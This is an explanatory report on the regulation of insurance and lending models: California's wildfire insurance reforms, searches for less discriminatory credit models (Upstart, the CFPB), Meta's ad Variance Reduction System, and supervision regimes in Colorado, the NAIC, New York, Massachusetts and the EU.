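California tried both to make wildfire areas profitable to insure and to require insurers to serve them. Insurers need the state's approval for their rates, and until recently they had to estimate catastrophe losses from past claims, which understate the risk if fires are getting worse. State Farm, the largest home insurer in the state, stopped accepting new customers in 2023 and announced in 2024 that it would drop about 72,000 policies on houses and apartments. In 2025 the state approved an emergency rate increase averaging 17 percent for State Farm's homeowners policies, and the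 company agreed to pause further mass non-renewals until the end of that year.

Under California regulations completed in late 2024, insurers may use computer models that forecast wildfire losses, and may charge customers for some of the cost of reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. An insurer that uses these options must work toward a market share in wildfire-distressed areas of at least 85 percent of its statewide share. A company that insures 20 of every 100 homes in the state would have to work toward insuring at least 17 of every 100 in those areas.

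The bargain addresses both parts of the problem. Higher prices make some low-value customers profitable, and the target discourages insurers from charging those prices while still avoiding distressed areas. But insurers may approach the target slowly, by increasing their coverage in these areas 5 percent every two years until they reach it. An insurer with 1,000 policies there would need to add only 50 in the first two years. The bargain also does nothing for homeowners who cannot afford the new price, and it helps the owner of a hillside mansion as much as a retired couple in a mobile home.

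The early evidence is mixed. Sumagaysay (2026), in *Insurers say they're starting to write new California homeowner policies*, reported that companies had begun to return, which the state's insurance department called a sign that the regulations were working. A free-market think tank also judged the reforms a success, though Sellers (2026), in *A free-market think-tank says California's insurance fix is working*, wrote that brokers had reason to be more cautious. An analysis described in Sumagaysay's article found that insurers were writing few policies in high-risk areas. Statewide sales are a poor measure of the reforms' success, because an insurer can expand in California while still avoiding the places the bargain was meant to help.

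In September 2026, 15 percent of California's home insurance market was still "nonstandard", as Rosanes (2026) reported in *California's homeowners insurance market is now 15% nonstandard*. This category includes the FAIR Plan and *surplus lines* insurers, which can cover risks that ordinary companies decline and do not need state approval for their rates.

The FAIR Plan then lost 4,951 residential policies in October, a rare monthly decline, according to Insurance Journal's *California FAIR Plan Residential Enrollment Declines* (2026). That is less than 1 percent of its policies. A 29.1 percent rate increase was also due that month, so some people may have left because of the price. Enrollment falls whether homeowners move to an ordinary insurer, move to a surplus lines company or give up insurance, but only the first is a success for the bargain. To tell these cases apart, the state would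 have to record who, if anyone, next insures each home that leaves the plan.

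## Searching for a less discriminatory model

A borrower who challenges a lender's policy under the disparate impact test may have to propose another policy that works as well with a smaller disparity. If the policy is a machine-learning model, software can generate hundreds of alternatives. Some are likely to qualify because, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains, there are often many equally accurate ways to choose among applicants, and some have less disparate impact than others. Computer scientists call this *model multiplicity*.

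Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes about different people. Suppose each misjudges 100 of 1,000 applicants. The first refuses 30 Black applicants who would have repaid, while the second refuses 10 and makes 20 more mistakes about other applicants. A lender that looks only at accuracy has no reason to prefer either model and may choose the first by accident.

Until now, firms have had little incentive to look for less discriminatory models. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that nearly every model with a disparate impact has a less discriminatory alternative, so firms should have a duty to make reasonable efforts to find one.

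### How the search works

The lender first decides what the model must predict, such as whether a borrower will default within two years. Every candidate model must predict the same outcome so that the lender can compare their accuracy.

The lender then trains many versions of the model. It can leave out variables, adjust the settings that control the model's complexity, or give some past borrowers more weight. It can also change the *training objective*, the quantity that the software minimizes when it fits the model. Ordinary training minimizes prediction error. A search might minimize this instead:

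prediction error + λ × disparity

The lender chooses λ (lambda), which sets the penalty for disparity. If λ is zero, the result is the ordinary model. As λ rises, the software produces a model with a smaller disparity but more prediction error.

Most searches compare versions of a single type of model. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) calls this a "vertical" search and uses mortgage lending to demonstrate a "horizontal" one, which also compares different types of model.

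In this invented example, 8,000 white people and 2,000 Black people apply for loans, and the lender will approve 6,000 of them. For simplicity, suppose the lender can tell from past records who would have repaid. The adverse impact ratio is the Black approval rate divided by the white approval rate. The last two columns show how each model performs on another 10,000 applicants whose records the lender did not use in the search.

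| Model | White applicants approved | Black applicants approved | Adverse impact ratio | Default rate | Ratio on new applicants | Default rate on new applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: current model | 5,040 (63%) | 960 (48%) | 0.76 | 5.0% | 0.76 | 5.1% |
| B: one variable removed | 4,960 (62%) | 1,040 (52%) | 0.84 | 5.1% | 0.83 | 5.2% |
| C: small penalty | 4,880 (61%) | 1,120 (56%) | 0.92 | 5.2% | 0.82 | 5.7% |
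| D: large penalty | 4,800 (60%) | 1,200 (60%) | 1.00 | 6.0% | 0.97 | 6.4% |
| E: different settings | 5,000 (62.5%) | 1,000 (50%) | 0.80 | 5.3% | 0.80 | 5.4% |

The lender can plot each model's default rate against its ratio. It can discard E, because B has fewer defaults and a smaller disparity. Among the other alternatives, C looks best in the search because it removes most of the disparity with only 12 more defaults than A. But with new applicants, most of C's advantage disappears and B does better on both measures.

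On the new applicants, B produces six more defaults than A. If each default costs $5,000, B costs the lender $30,000 more, or $5 per loan. The law does not specify whether a model that costs this much more serves the lender's needs as well as the old one.

### Why gains can vanish

A search tends to pick models that look better than they are because of chance in the data. In the example, chance alone typically moves the measured ratio by about 0.02. Suppose the lender tests 200 models whose true ratios are all 0.76. If their errors were unrelated, the highest measured ratio would probably be about 0.81, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule even though that model is no better than the others. In practice the errors are related because the lender tests every model on the same applicants, which reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

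New data is essential because a rule can fit past borrowers perfectly and still be useless for the next applicant. Anyone with a list of past borrowers could write a rule that approves exactly those who repaid. They could also write one that produces any approval ratio a critic wants, and it would be just as useless for new applicants.

*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) gives some grounds for optimism. In its experiments on real data, disparate impact often differed by about 20 percent between the highest and lowest models, while accuracy varied little. The main exception was random forests, a type of model, trained on mortgage records. Choosing the one with the least disparate impact might have reduced accuracy by about 5 percent.

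These experiments used public data with fewer records and variables than a large lender has, so the results may not apply to large lenders. The study also tested a method for deciding when to stop searching. After each batch of models, the method calculates an upper limit on the improvement from further searching, which a firm can compare with the cost of training more models. The method could help a lender show that it made a reasonable effort, though it would not cover types of model that the lender never tried.

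### Is the search itself discrimination?

The lender needs each past applicant's race, or an estimate of it, to measure the disparity. Critics can argue that choosing a model this way is itself disparate treatment. The Supreme Court strengthened that argument in 2023 when it ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. The law review edition of *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* discusses the decision among possible objections to its proposal.

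The objection is weakest when the lender uses race only to compare finished models. Suppose the lender drops a variable and finds that the disparity shrinks. The new model still applies one formula to everyone and contains no information about race. Choosing it resembles the mortgage lender's earlier choice between an income rule and a payment limit.

A penalty for disparity goes further, because race then helps determine how much weight each variable gets. The software might reduce the disparity by rewarding something common among Black applicants but unrelated to repayment, such as living in a particular ZIP code. That would come close to adding points for race. To guard against this, the lender could require every variable to predict repayment among people of the same race.

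### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart's lending platform uses a machine-learning model to approve and price loans for banks and investors. The model takes in unusual information, including where an applicant went to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. That December, the company agreed with the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, monitor the model.

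Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' average entrance exam scores. It grouped them by graduates' incomes instead, and adjusted those incomes so that minority-serving colleges had the same average as others.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) found an adverse impact ratio below 0.90 for Black applicants. The monitor used 0.90 as the threshold for searching for a less discriminatory model, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. It found no single variable that was a close proxy for race, sex or age, meaning one that helps the model solely or largely because it is correlated with the trait. Its method could not detect proxies that the model might create by combining variables.

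The monitor's software searched for combinations of variables that reduced the disparity, retrained the model on them and adjusted its settings. The monitor would not recommend a model that created a significant disparity for another group, or one that was meaningfully less accurate at predicting risk for that group.

Upstart measured accuracy by *cross-validation*, which means dividing past borrowers into, say, five groups, training the model on four, testing it on the fifth, and repeating until each group has been the test group. Upstart then averaged the errors. The monitor calculated that this average would typically vary by about 10 points with different data, so it proposed accepting an alternative whose average error was no more than 10 points worse than the current model's.

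Most candidates failed. The monitor focused on two:

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in average error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Approval disparities | Smaller for Black and Hispanic applicants | Adverse impact ratio of at least 0.90 for every group |
| Applicants accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

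Upstart earns a fee when an applicant accepts a loan, so both alternatives would have directly increased its revenue while reducing its partners' expected profit. The profit estimates assume that the current model's predictions are correct, but in one check on past borrowers, all three models overestimated defaults. The data also excluded people Upstart had refused, so nobody knew how many of them would have repaid.

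Model 2 was as good as the current model at identifying borrowers who would default. Model 4 wrongly flagged fewer people who would repay, but missed more who would default. The monitor concluded that Model 2 would probably have been a viable alternative and did not recommend Model 4. Upstart updated its model before the analysis was complete, so the monitor recommended that the company repeat the search on newer versions.

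Another test checked whether small differences in accuracy last. The monitor trained a simplified version of the current model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points worse for other borrowers from the same period, but only 0.4 points worse for loans made in early 2019, where it did better in two of five subsets. However, the monitor had used records up to early 2021 to decide which variables the alternative should leave out, so the test was not entirely independent.

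### How much accuracy can a lender lose?

By the end of the monitorship, Upstart had adopted nearly all the recommendations, including the 0.90 trigger and disparity tests before every model update. It rejected the 10-point standard, and the two sides never agreed on it, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024).

Suppose the current model's errors on five groups of borrowers are 985, 990, 1,000, 1,010 and 1,015 points, and an alternative's error is exactly 5 points higher on each. Upstart would compare the two models group by group and reject the alternative as clearly less accurate, because its error is higher every time. The monitor would instead estimate how much the current model's average error might vary by chance, which is about 5.7 points here. It would accept the alternative because its average error is only 5 points higher.

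Upstart's method is the better way to test whether one model is more accurate than the other. An unusual group of borrowers affects both models, so comparing the models on the same people removes much of the noise. But the method does not show whether the difference is large enough to matter. Upstart said that even small differences mattered because its business depended on investors who were highly sensitive to the accuracy of its predictions.

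The monitor replied that a lender has already optimized its current model for accuracy, so most alternatives will be at least slightly less accurate. A lender that insists on equal accuracy will rarely adopt an alternative, and its testing may become "window-dressing." Some lenders accept some loss of accuracy, for example by rejecting an alternative only if a standard measure of accuracy falls by 5 percent.

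The monitor's standard has its own flaw, because the loss it permits depends on how much testing the lender does. The monitor estimated that with the 15 or more tests Upstart normally ran, the permitted loss would shrink from 10 points to about 5, and Model 2 would barely have passed, even though the cost of using it would have been the same. A limit based on lost profit would address the business question more directly, but estimating that loss requires assumptions about which model is right.

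Protect Borrowers (2024), which published the parties' joint announcement, reported that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities." More precisely, the final report found some differences in interest rates for Black, Hispanic and female applicants, but none large enough to meet the monitor's threshold for further review.

Upstart also developed a search method called *adversarial debiasing*, in which a second model looks for disparities in the first and sends back corrections during training. Citing the operating cost, the company planned to use this method mainly when the adverse impact ratio fell below 0.80, and to keep using a more traditional search between 0.80 and 0.90. Upstart said its approach could substantially reduce disparities, but neither the monitor, Relman Colfax, nor anyone else outside the company had confirmed this. Relman Colfax had tested alternatives, but Upstart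 never put them into use.

### What the CFPB's examiners found

The CFPB could demand lenders' data without their agreement. Its examiners looked for less discriminatory models at credit card companies and published the results in *Supervisory Highlights* (2025).

Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white applicants in both approvals and pricing, and the lenders' credit scoring models contributed to some of the disparities. Examiners used open-source debiasing software to build alternative models with the same type of algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models they reviewed, they found alternatives that appeared to cut disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well.

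The bureau told the lenders to do their own searches. They had to record what business need each model served, how they would measure whether it met that need, and how each alternative affected accuracy. A lender could keep its existing model, but it had to document why.

At car lenders, the examiners found models with more than a thousand variables. The lenders kept any variable that seemed to improve accuracy, without measuring by how much, even if it was among the best predictors of a protected trait. They also had not checked whether the reasons they gave to rejected applicants were accurate. The bureau ordered them to review each variable before using it and to look for alternatives.

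These findings suggest that Upstart's model was not unusual in having a less discriminatory alternative. But the bureau did not name the lenders or report how many models it examined, how much the disparities shrank or how much accuracy the alternatives lost. Its claim that accuracy was "comparable" could therefore be open to the same dispute that Upstart had with its monitor.

The bureau released the findings on the Friday before the presidential inauguration in January 2025, according to a podcast by the law firm Troutman. Some lenders had begun to set up searches by then. In 2026 the bureau abandoned the effects test, which removed the legal basis for the orders. The lenders are anonymous, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether they kept searching.

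Mortgage lenders, and lenders in states with their own disparate impact rules, still have legal reasons to search.

### Correcting Meta's ad delivery

A firm can also correct its model's outputs without changing the model. In lending, this could mean giving Black applicants a lower passing score, which would be disparate treatment. Meta corrects outputs when it decides who sees housing advertisements.

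The Justice Department sued Meta in June 2022, alleging that its algorithms discriminated in choosing who saw these ads. To settle, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, and stopped using one of its audience selection tools for housing ads, according to the Justice Department's page on the case. It also agreed to build what it called the Variance Reduction System.

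The system compares an ad's actual audience with its eligible audience, the users who match the advertiser's criteria and have recently seen any ad on Meta. Suppose women received 55 percent of all the ads shown to eligible users in the past 30 days, but only 43 percent of the showings of a particular apartment ad. The *variance* is 12 percent, because 12 of every 100 showings would have to move from men to women to match the eligible audience. The formula is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' shares:

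½ × (|45% − 57%| + |55% − 43%|) = 12%

Users report their own gender, while Meta estimates race from surnames and ZIP codes.

If the variance is too high, the system changes the ad's bids. Suppose ad quality plays no part, and the apartment ad is worth 4 cents in an auction to reach a woman while the best rival ad is worth 5 cents. Multiplying the apartment ad's bid by 1.3 raises the ad's value to 5.2 cents, so the woman sees it. The software that makes these changes uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the viewer to predict which adjustment will reduce the variance. It does not receive the viewer's race or gender.

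Meta had to keep the variance below 10 percent for a specified share of its housing ads and below 5 percent for another specified share, and the required shares rose in stages. The table covers ads shown more than about 1,000 times. The first results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), and the later targets come from Imana and colleagues.

| Measure | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Later target |
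|---|---|---|---|
| Gender variance of 10% or less | 82.6% of ads | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| Gender variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% |
| Race variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Race variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% |

Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid with the Justice Department's consent, recalculated these results and got the same figures. But it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, so it could check Meta's arithmetic more thoroughly than the underlying counts. When Guidehouse tested Meta's method on artificial data, the random noise that Meta adds to protect privacy increased the average variance from 5.0 to 6.7 percent, so the noise probably made Meta's compliance look worse.

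Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying 36 pairs of identical ads and labeling one ad in each pair as housing to turn the system on. The ads were for other things, including hair products and golf, because Meta may reject a housing ad without the label. They used half the pairs to measure variance by race. In all 18, the variance was above 10 percent without the system and below 10 percent with it. In 15 of them, it was below 5 percent with the system.

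The researchers did not know the exact makeup of the eligible audience, so they estimated it from the average audience of the ads run with the system on. The audiences for those ads were therefore likely to be close to the estimate. The experiment still shows that the system made the audiences for very different ads more alike.

With the same budget, ads reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average when Meta's system was on, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12 percent. In four of six tests with the hair product ad, both of the groups compared saw it less, so the system had narrowed the gap partly by reducing access for everyone. When the researchers instead divided an ad's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost.

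The targets also have loopholes. They count showings instead of people, so an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as reaching the genders equally. They also give small and large ads equal weight. The later target for race lets 19 percent of ads exceed a variance of 10 percent. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19 percent accounted for 79 percent of all showings, so Meta could theoretically meet the target while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this, but recommended separate targets for large and small ads.

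Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement's targets do not cover. The hair product ad's audience was 60 to 65 percent Black without the system, 43 to 44 percent Black when the ad was labeled as housing, and 55 to 60 percent Black when it was labeled as a job or credit ad. This comparison used only one ad, repeated with three audiences, but it suggests that the system worked less well where nobody outside Meta was checking its results.

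When it set the targets, the Justice Department announced that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has run the system in the same form since that date. The Fair Housing Act still applies to its housing ads, and researchers could repeat the paired tests without Meta's permission or data.

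## Supervising models after the rules are written

The law firm that monitored Upstart could test the company's model because Upstart had agreed to supply the data. A regulator that oversees hundreds of insurers or lenders has to decide which records to demand from all of them, and it needs staff who can analyze those records.

### Five records to ask for

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
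|---|---|---|
| The optimizer's objective and constraints | A system built to maximize profit or retention | Harm that nobody intended |
| Every model's inputs | A forbidden variable, or past price increases used to predict loyalty | Proxies formed by combining permitted variables |
| Each customer's price before and after adjustment | People who pay more than their indicated premium | Errors in the indicated premium |
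| Refusals and non-renewals, with reasons | Stricter standards for some groups | People who never applied |
| A dated record of changes | Harm that began with a new model or setting | Changes that nobody logged |

Prices are the most direct evidence of overcharging. The premiums that Allstate gave Maryland showed how little of each overpayment the company planned to return. But comparing prices with indicated premiums relies on the insurer's own estimate of cost. Suppose an insurer reports that new and long-standing customers both cost $750 a year, and charges everyone $800. If long-standing customers actually cost $650 on average, the insurer earns $150 on each of them and $50 on each new customer, yet every price equals the indicated premium. To detect this difference, the supervisor also needs later claims records for large groups of customers.

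A record of model changes matters because an annual average can hide a bad model. Suppose a lender receives the same number of applications in each half of the year and always approves 80 percent of white applicants. Its first model approves 72 percent of Black applicants, and the model it installs in July approves 62.4 percent. The adverse impact ratio falls from 0.90 to 0.78, which is below the four-fifths threshold, but the ratio for the whole year is 0.84, which passes. A supervisor who knows when the model changed can test the two periods separately.

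The record should also cover the settings around a model, because an insurer could leave its retention model unchanged but raise its limit on price increases from 5 to 20 percent. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August 2026 that approving a model may not be the same as approving its deployment, according to minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

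### Documents and outcome tests

Current systems of supervision rely more on documentation than on testing. A firm can meet a documentation requirement by describing how it looks for discrimination, but to meet a testing requirement it has to measure whom it refused or what it charged.

| System | Documents | Outcome tests | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Policies, model inventory, explanations of changes, annual report | Tests for racial discrimination, under separate state requirements | Life, car and health insurers that use external data |
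| NAIC bulletin and questionnaire | Written AI program, answers to regulators | Insurers describe their own tests | Insurers, depending on the state |
| New York circular | Written assessment and governance policies | Assessment of disproportionate effects | Underwriting and pricing |
| Earnest settlement | Model inventory and applicant-level data | Annual fair lending tests | One student lender |
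| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, logs, risk management | Accuracy tests and checks of data for bias | Credit scoring, and life and health insurance pricing |

### Colorado's insurance rules

Colorado's 2021 law forbids insurers to use external consumer data, or models that rely on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex, disability and other protected traits. A model breaks the law if it is correlated with such a trait and harms people with that trait disproportionately, by more than its relationship to insurance costs reasonably justifies. A price can therefore be related to cost and still be illegal.

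The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Amended Regulation 10-1-1* (2025) sets out how insurers must govern these models. The original version applied to life insurers from November 2023. The amendment extended it to car and health insurers from October 15, 2025, with a progress report due that December and full compliance by July 1, 2026.

An insurer's board or a board committee must oversee the system. The insurer must keep an inventory of its external data and models, with version numbers, purposes and outputs, and explain every material change. It must check whether models become less accurate over time, and give people who receive an adverse decision enough information to do something about it. The insurer remains responsible for models it buys, though a vendor may send documents directly to the state.

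Each year the insurer submits a report of at most ten pages, which must cover 13 parts of its program. An officer signs it to attest that the company complies. If no officer can attest to this, the company must submit a plan to correct the problem.

External data includes credit scores, purchasing habits, education and telematics (records of how a person drives), but not the insurer's own records of a customer's past renewals and price increases. A retention model that used only the insurer's own records would probably fall outside the regulation, even if the insurer used it to overcharge loyal customers. The regulation's program covers only discrimination by race, although the law protects other traits, and the regulation does not cover home insurance.

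The regulation requires insurers to describe their quantitative tests, but separate requirements set the tests themselves. In a 2023 draft for life insurers, the division proposed that companies estimate customers' race from names and addresses, then investigate further if they found a statistically significant gap of at least 5 percentage points in approvals or 5 percent in premiums. If the race estimates had the same unrelated labeling errors as in the earlier lending example, a true gap of 6 points in approvals would measure about 4, and the company would pass.

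### The NAIC's bulletin and questionnaire

In December 2023 the NAIC adopted a model bulletin on AI. According to *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026* (Mills, 2026), 23 states and Washington, D.C. had adopted it by early 2026. The bulletin calls for each insurer to keep a written program for managing its AI systems. It encourages testing for errors and bias but prescribes no method and sets no limit on disparities.

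The NAIC then wrote a questionnaire to help regulators check these programs. Twelve states, including California, Colorado and Florida, began piloting it in March 2026. Some used it in examinations they had already planned, and others sent it out separately. The NAIC renamed it from the "AI Systems Evaluation Tool" to the "AI Risk Evaluation Supplement" to reduce confusion about its purpose. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that it is not a certification program, a rating system or a new law.

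The August draft has four parts, called exhibits:

- **Exhibit A** counts AI systems by activity, such as marketing, pricing and claims, and separately counts the models that directly affect consumers and those with a material effect on the insurer's finances.
- **Exhibit B** covers the insurer's AI program, including the board's role, complaints and vendors.
- **Exhibit C** covers individual high-risk models, including their version, purpose, limitations and last test.
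- **Exhibit D** covers 24 named types of data, from aerial images to voice analysis, and where the insurer got them.

The draft lists price optimization and retention modeling as examples of insurers' activities, so a regulator could use Exhibit A to find out whether an insurer does either. Exhibit A also has separate columns for generalized linear models, a family of older statistical methods. Allstate's retention models use a logit link, so they would probably belong in those columns, and a review limited to newer kinds of AI could miss them.

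None of the exhibits collects customers' prices or a list of refusals. Exhibit C records a model's purpose but not the constraints an optimizer follows when setting prices. States may add their own questions.

Insurers also have considerable control over what they report. They set the criteria for a high-risk model, and regulators may let them choose the threshold for *materiality*, which the draft defines by an insurer's financial position. Overcharging 5,000 people by $100 each would bring in $500,000, too little to matter to a large insurer's finances. An insurer that applied the same threshold to models that affect consumers could leave the model that overcharged them out of its report. An "adverse consumer outcome" also counts only if it violates insurance standards, so an insurer that considers its prices legal has none to report.

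One improvement from the pilot is that regulators now explicitly request an inventory of models with each one's risk and effects on consumers, according to the staff summary in the NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement*. In a letter published in the NAIC's *Combined Comments*, one industry association had asked the NAIC to drop Exhibit D, calling it burdensome and some of its data categories unclear, but the August draft kept it. The NAIC planned two more rounds of public comment before considering the final version at its fall meeting.

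### New York's circular

New York went further on testing. On July 11, 2024, its Department of Financial Services issued a circular describing a three-step assessment that insurers must document (Alston & Bird, 2024). The steps closely follow the disparate impact test. The insurer looks for a disproportionate effect, justifies any it finds, and searches for a less discriminatory variable or method. It must adopt any such alternative that meets its needs.

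The insurer does this assessment itself, without waiting for a complaint, which helps customers who would never learn that a model had harmed them. But the insurer also judges its own justification unless the department examines the file.

The circular applies to all companies authorized to write insurance in the state, including car, life and health insurers (Locke Lord's *New York DFS Issues Circular Letter No. 7*). But it covers only underwriting and pricing, so an insurer could pass every test even if its advertisements never reached some neighborhoods. Hinshaw's *NYSDFS Issues Final Circular for Insurers on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes it as guidance that signals the department's enforcement priorities, so its practical effect depends on whether the department keeps those priorities.

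### The Earnest settlement

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about its lending (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). Earnest denied the allegations and admitted no violation.

The main challenge to the model concerned the *Cohort Default Rate*, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Earnest used it to score refinancing applicants. Two applicants with the same income and debts could get different scores because one had attended a college where more students defaulted. The state alleged that Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white applicants to lose points this way.

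The state also objected to a rule that automatically refused anyone who was neither a citizen nor a green card holder. Earnest applied the rule before these people could complete an application, so a file of only completed applications would have left them out.

Earnest's written reasons for refusals were unreliable too. Employees chose the reasons from a menu that sometimes lacked some of the educational variables in the model. When the real reason was missing, they picked another. A supervisor who relied on the recorded reasons would have underestimated how often education led to a refusal.

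Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model, for example by offering a better rate to someone who worked at a top law firm. The company had no consistent way to record these decisions. The state alleged that Earnest later designed another model at least partly to imitate past refinancing decisions, which could have carried the underwriters' biases into the new model.

Earnest's settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, requires the company to test its underwriting models and automatic refusal rules every year and after events such as a model update. Earnest may not use the Cohort Default Rate or a college's rank in any model. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, how it used the prediction, the decision, the price and any later default. It must also record each model's training data, settings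 and dates of use. The attorney general can demand the raw data for Massachusetts customers.

These records are close to the full set a supervisor needs, and they include the loan's outcome, which shows whether the predictions were right. But the settlement sets no maximum disparity and does not require a search for a less discriminatory model, so Earnest could find a large disparity and argue that its model was justified.

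The settlement also came after Earnest had stopped using the Cohort Default Rate in September 2017 and the immigration rule in June 2023. It keeps both from returning but cannot have caused those changes. The money went to the state, which may give some of it to consumers but does not have to. Earnest has up to 330 days to review its practices, correct problems and submit its first full report, and must then report annually for three years.

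### Europe's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it evaluates a person's creditworthiness or sets a credit score, unless its purpose is to detect financial fraud. Systems that assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance are also high-risk, but those for car and home insurance are not. If Ruth and Daniel lived in France, the Act would class the model that scored Daniel's loan application as high-risk, but not the one that priced Ruth's car insurance.

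The Act requires developers of high-risk systems to manage risks, examine their data for bias, document how the system works, and design it to keep logs and allow human oversight. Lenders and insurers must assess how the system could affect people's fundamental rights before they first use it. Under strict conditions, developers may process sensitive data such as ethnic origin to detect and correct bias, which partly addresses the problem privacy law creates for testing. The Act sets no limit on differences in approvals or prices between groups.

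These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them (Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026)). They will now apply from December 2, 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so there is no evidence yet of how they affect borrowers or policyholders.

### Does supervision change outcomes?

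The American insurance rules have produced little evidence either. The NAIC surveyed the companies in its pilot about their experience with the questionnaire. The survey can show whether the questions are workable, but not whether any customer's price or chance of acceptance changed.

Imsirovic suggested that a supervisor could better test an insurer's program by asking what happened when monitoring found a problem, and whether the company changed a threshold, limited the model's use or added human review. The supervisor should also ask for a case in which an employee overruled the model. The answer he hears most often from insurers, usually in conversation, is that a human is involved, but he said he had not seen much documentation of it.

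Regulators are still learning how insurers use these systems. In November 2026 California's insurance department, one of the pilot participants, was asking companies about their use of AI and planning a public workshop (Insurance Journal, *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned*, 2026). Many commenters on the NAIC's plans said that its AI working group had limited capacity (Mondaq, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group*).

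If a state had 200 insurers with ten important models each, and two specialists who could each examine 25 models a year, they would need 40 years to examine every model once. If each insurer instead supplied customer-level prices and expected costs in a standard format, the specialists could run the same test on all 200 and spend their time investigating the insurers with the worst results.

Insurers disclose little about their models because a competitor could copy them. Under the NAIC's draft, regulators would keep insurers' answers confidential under their states' laws, and Colorado's regulation applies a confidentiality provision to the documents collected under it. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the regulator's work. The Markup could analyze Allstate's plan only because it obtained the policy data. A regulator could keep the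 formulas secret and still publish results, such as each company's average margins on new and long-standing customers.

Supervision can end while the law that justified it remains in force. Congress nullified the CFPB's guidance on car loans in 2018, and the bureau later abandoned the legal theory behind its orders that lenders search for less discriminatory credit models. The UK's regulator stopped requiring yearly attestations on renewal pricing after a few years. A company that expects supervision to end may write policies but postpone expensive changes to its models.

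States can fill some of the gap. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* describes the Earnest case as an example of state action after federal enforcement shrank. But Massachusetts relied partly on the federal credit statute, alleging that each use of the Cohort Default Rate violated it. The CFPB's 2026 rule would make that claim harder to win. The state also alleged that the practice was unfair under its own consumer protection law, which the federal rule did not change.

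Colorado's rules reached car insurers in 2025 and 2026. As with the bans on price optimization, researchers could measure what supervision achieves by comparing states, in this case on racial gaps in car insurance margins. They would need customer-level prices and expected costs, which Colorado does not require in its ten-page annual report.
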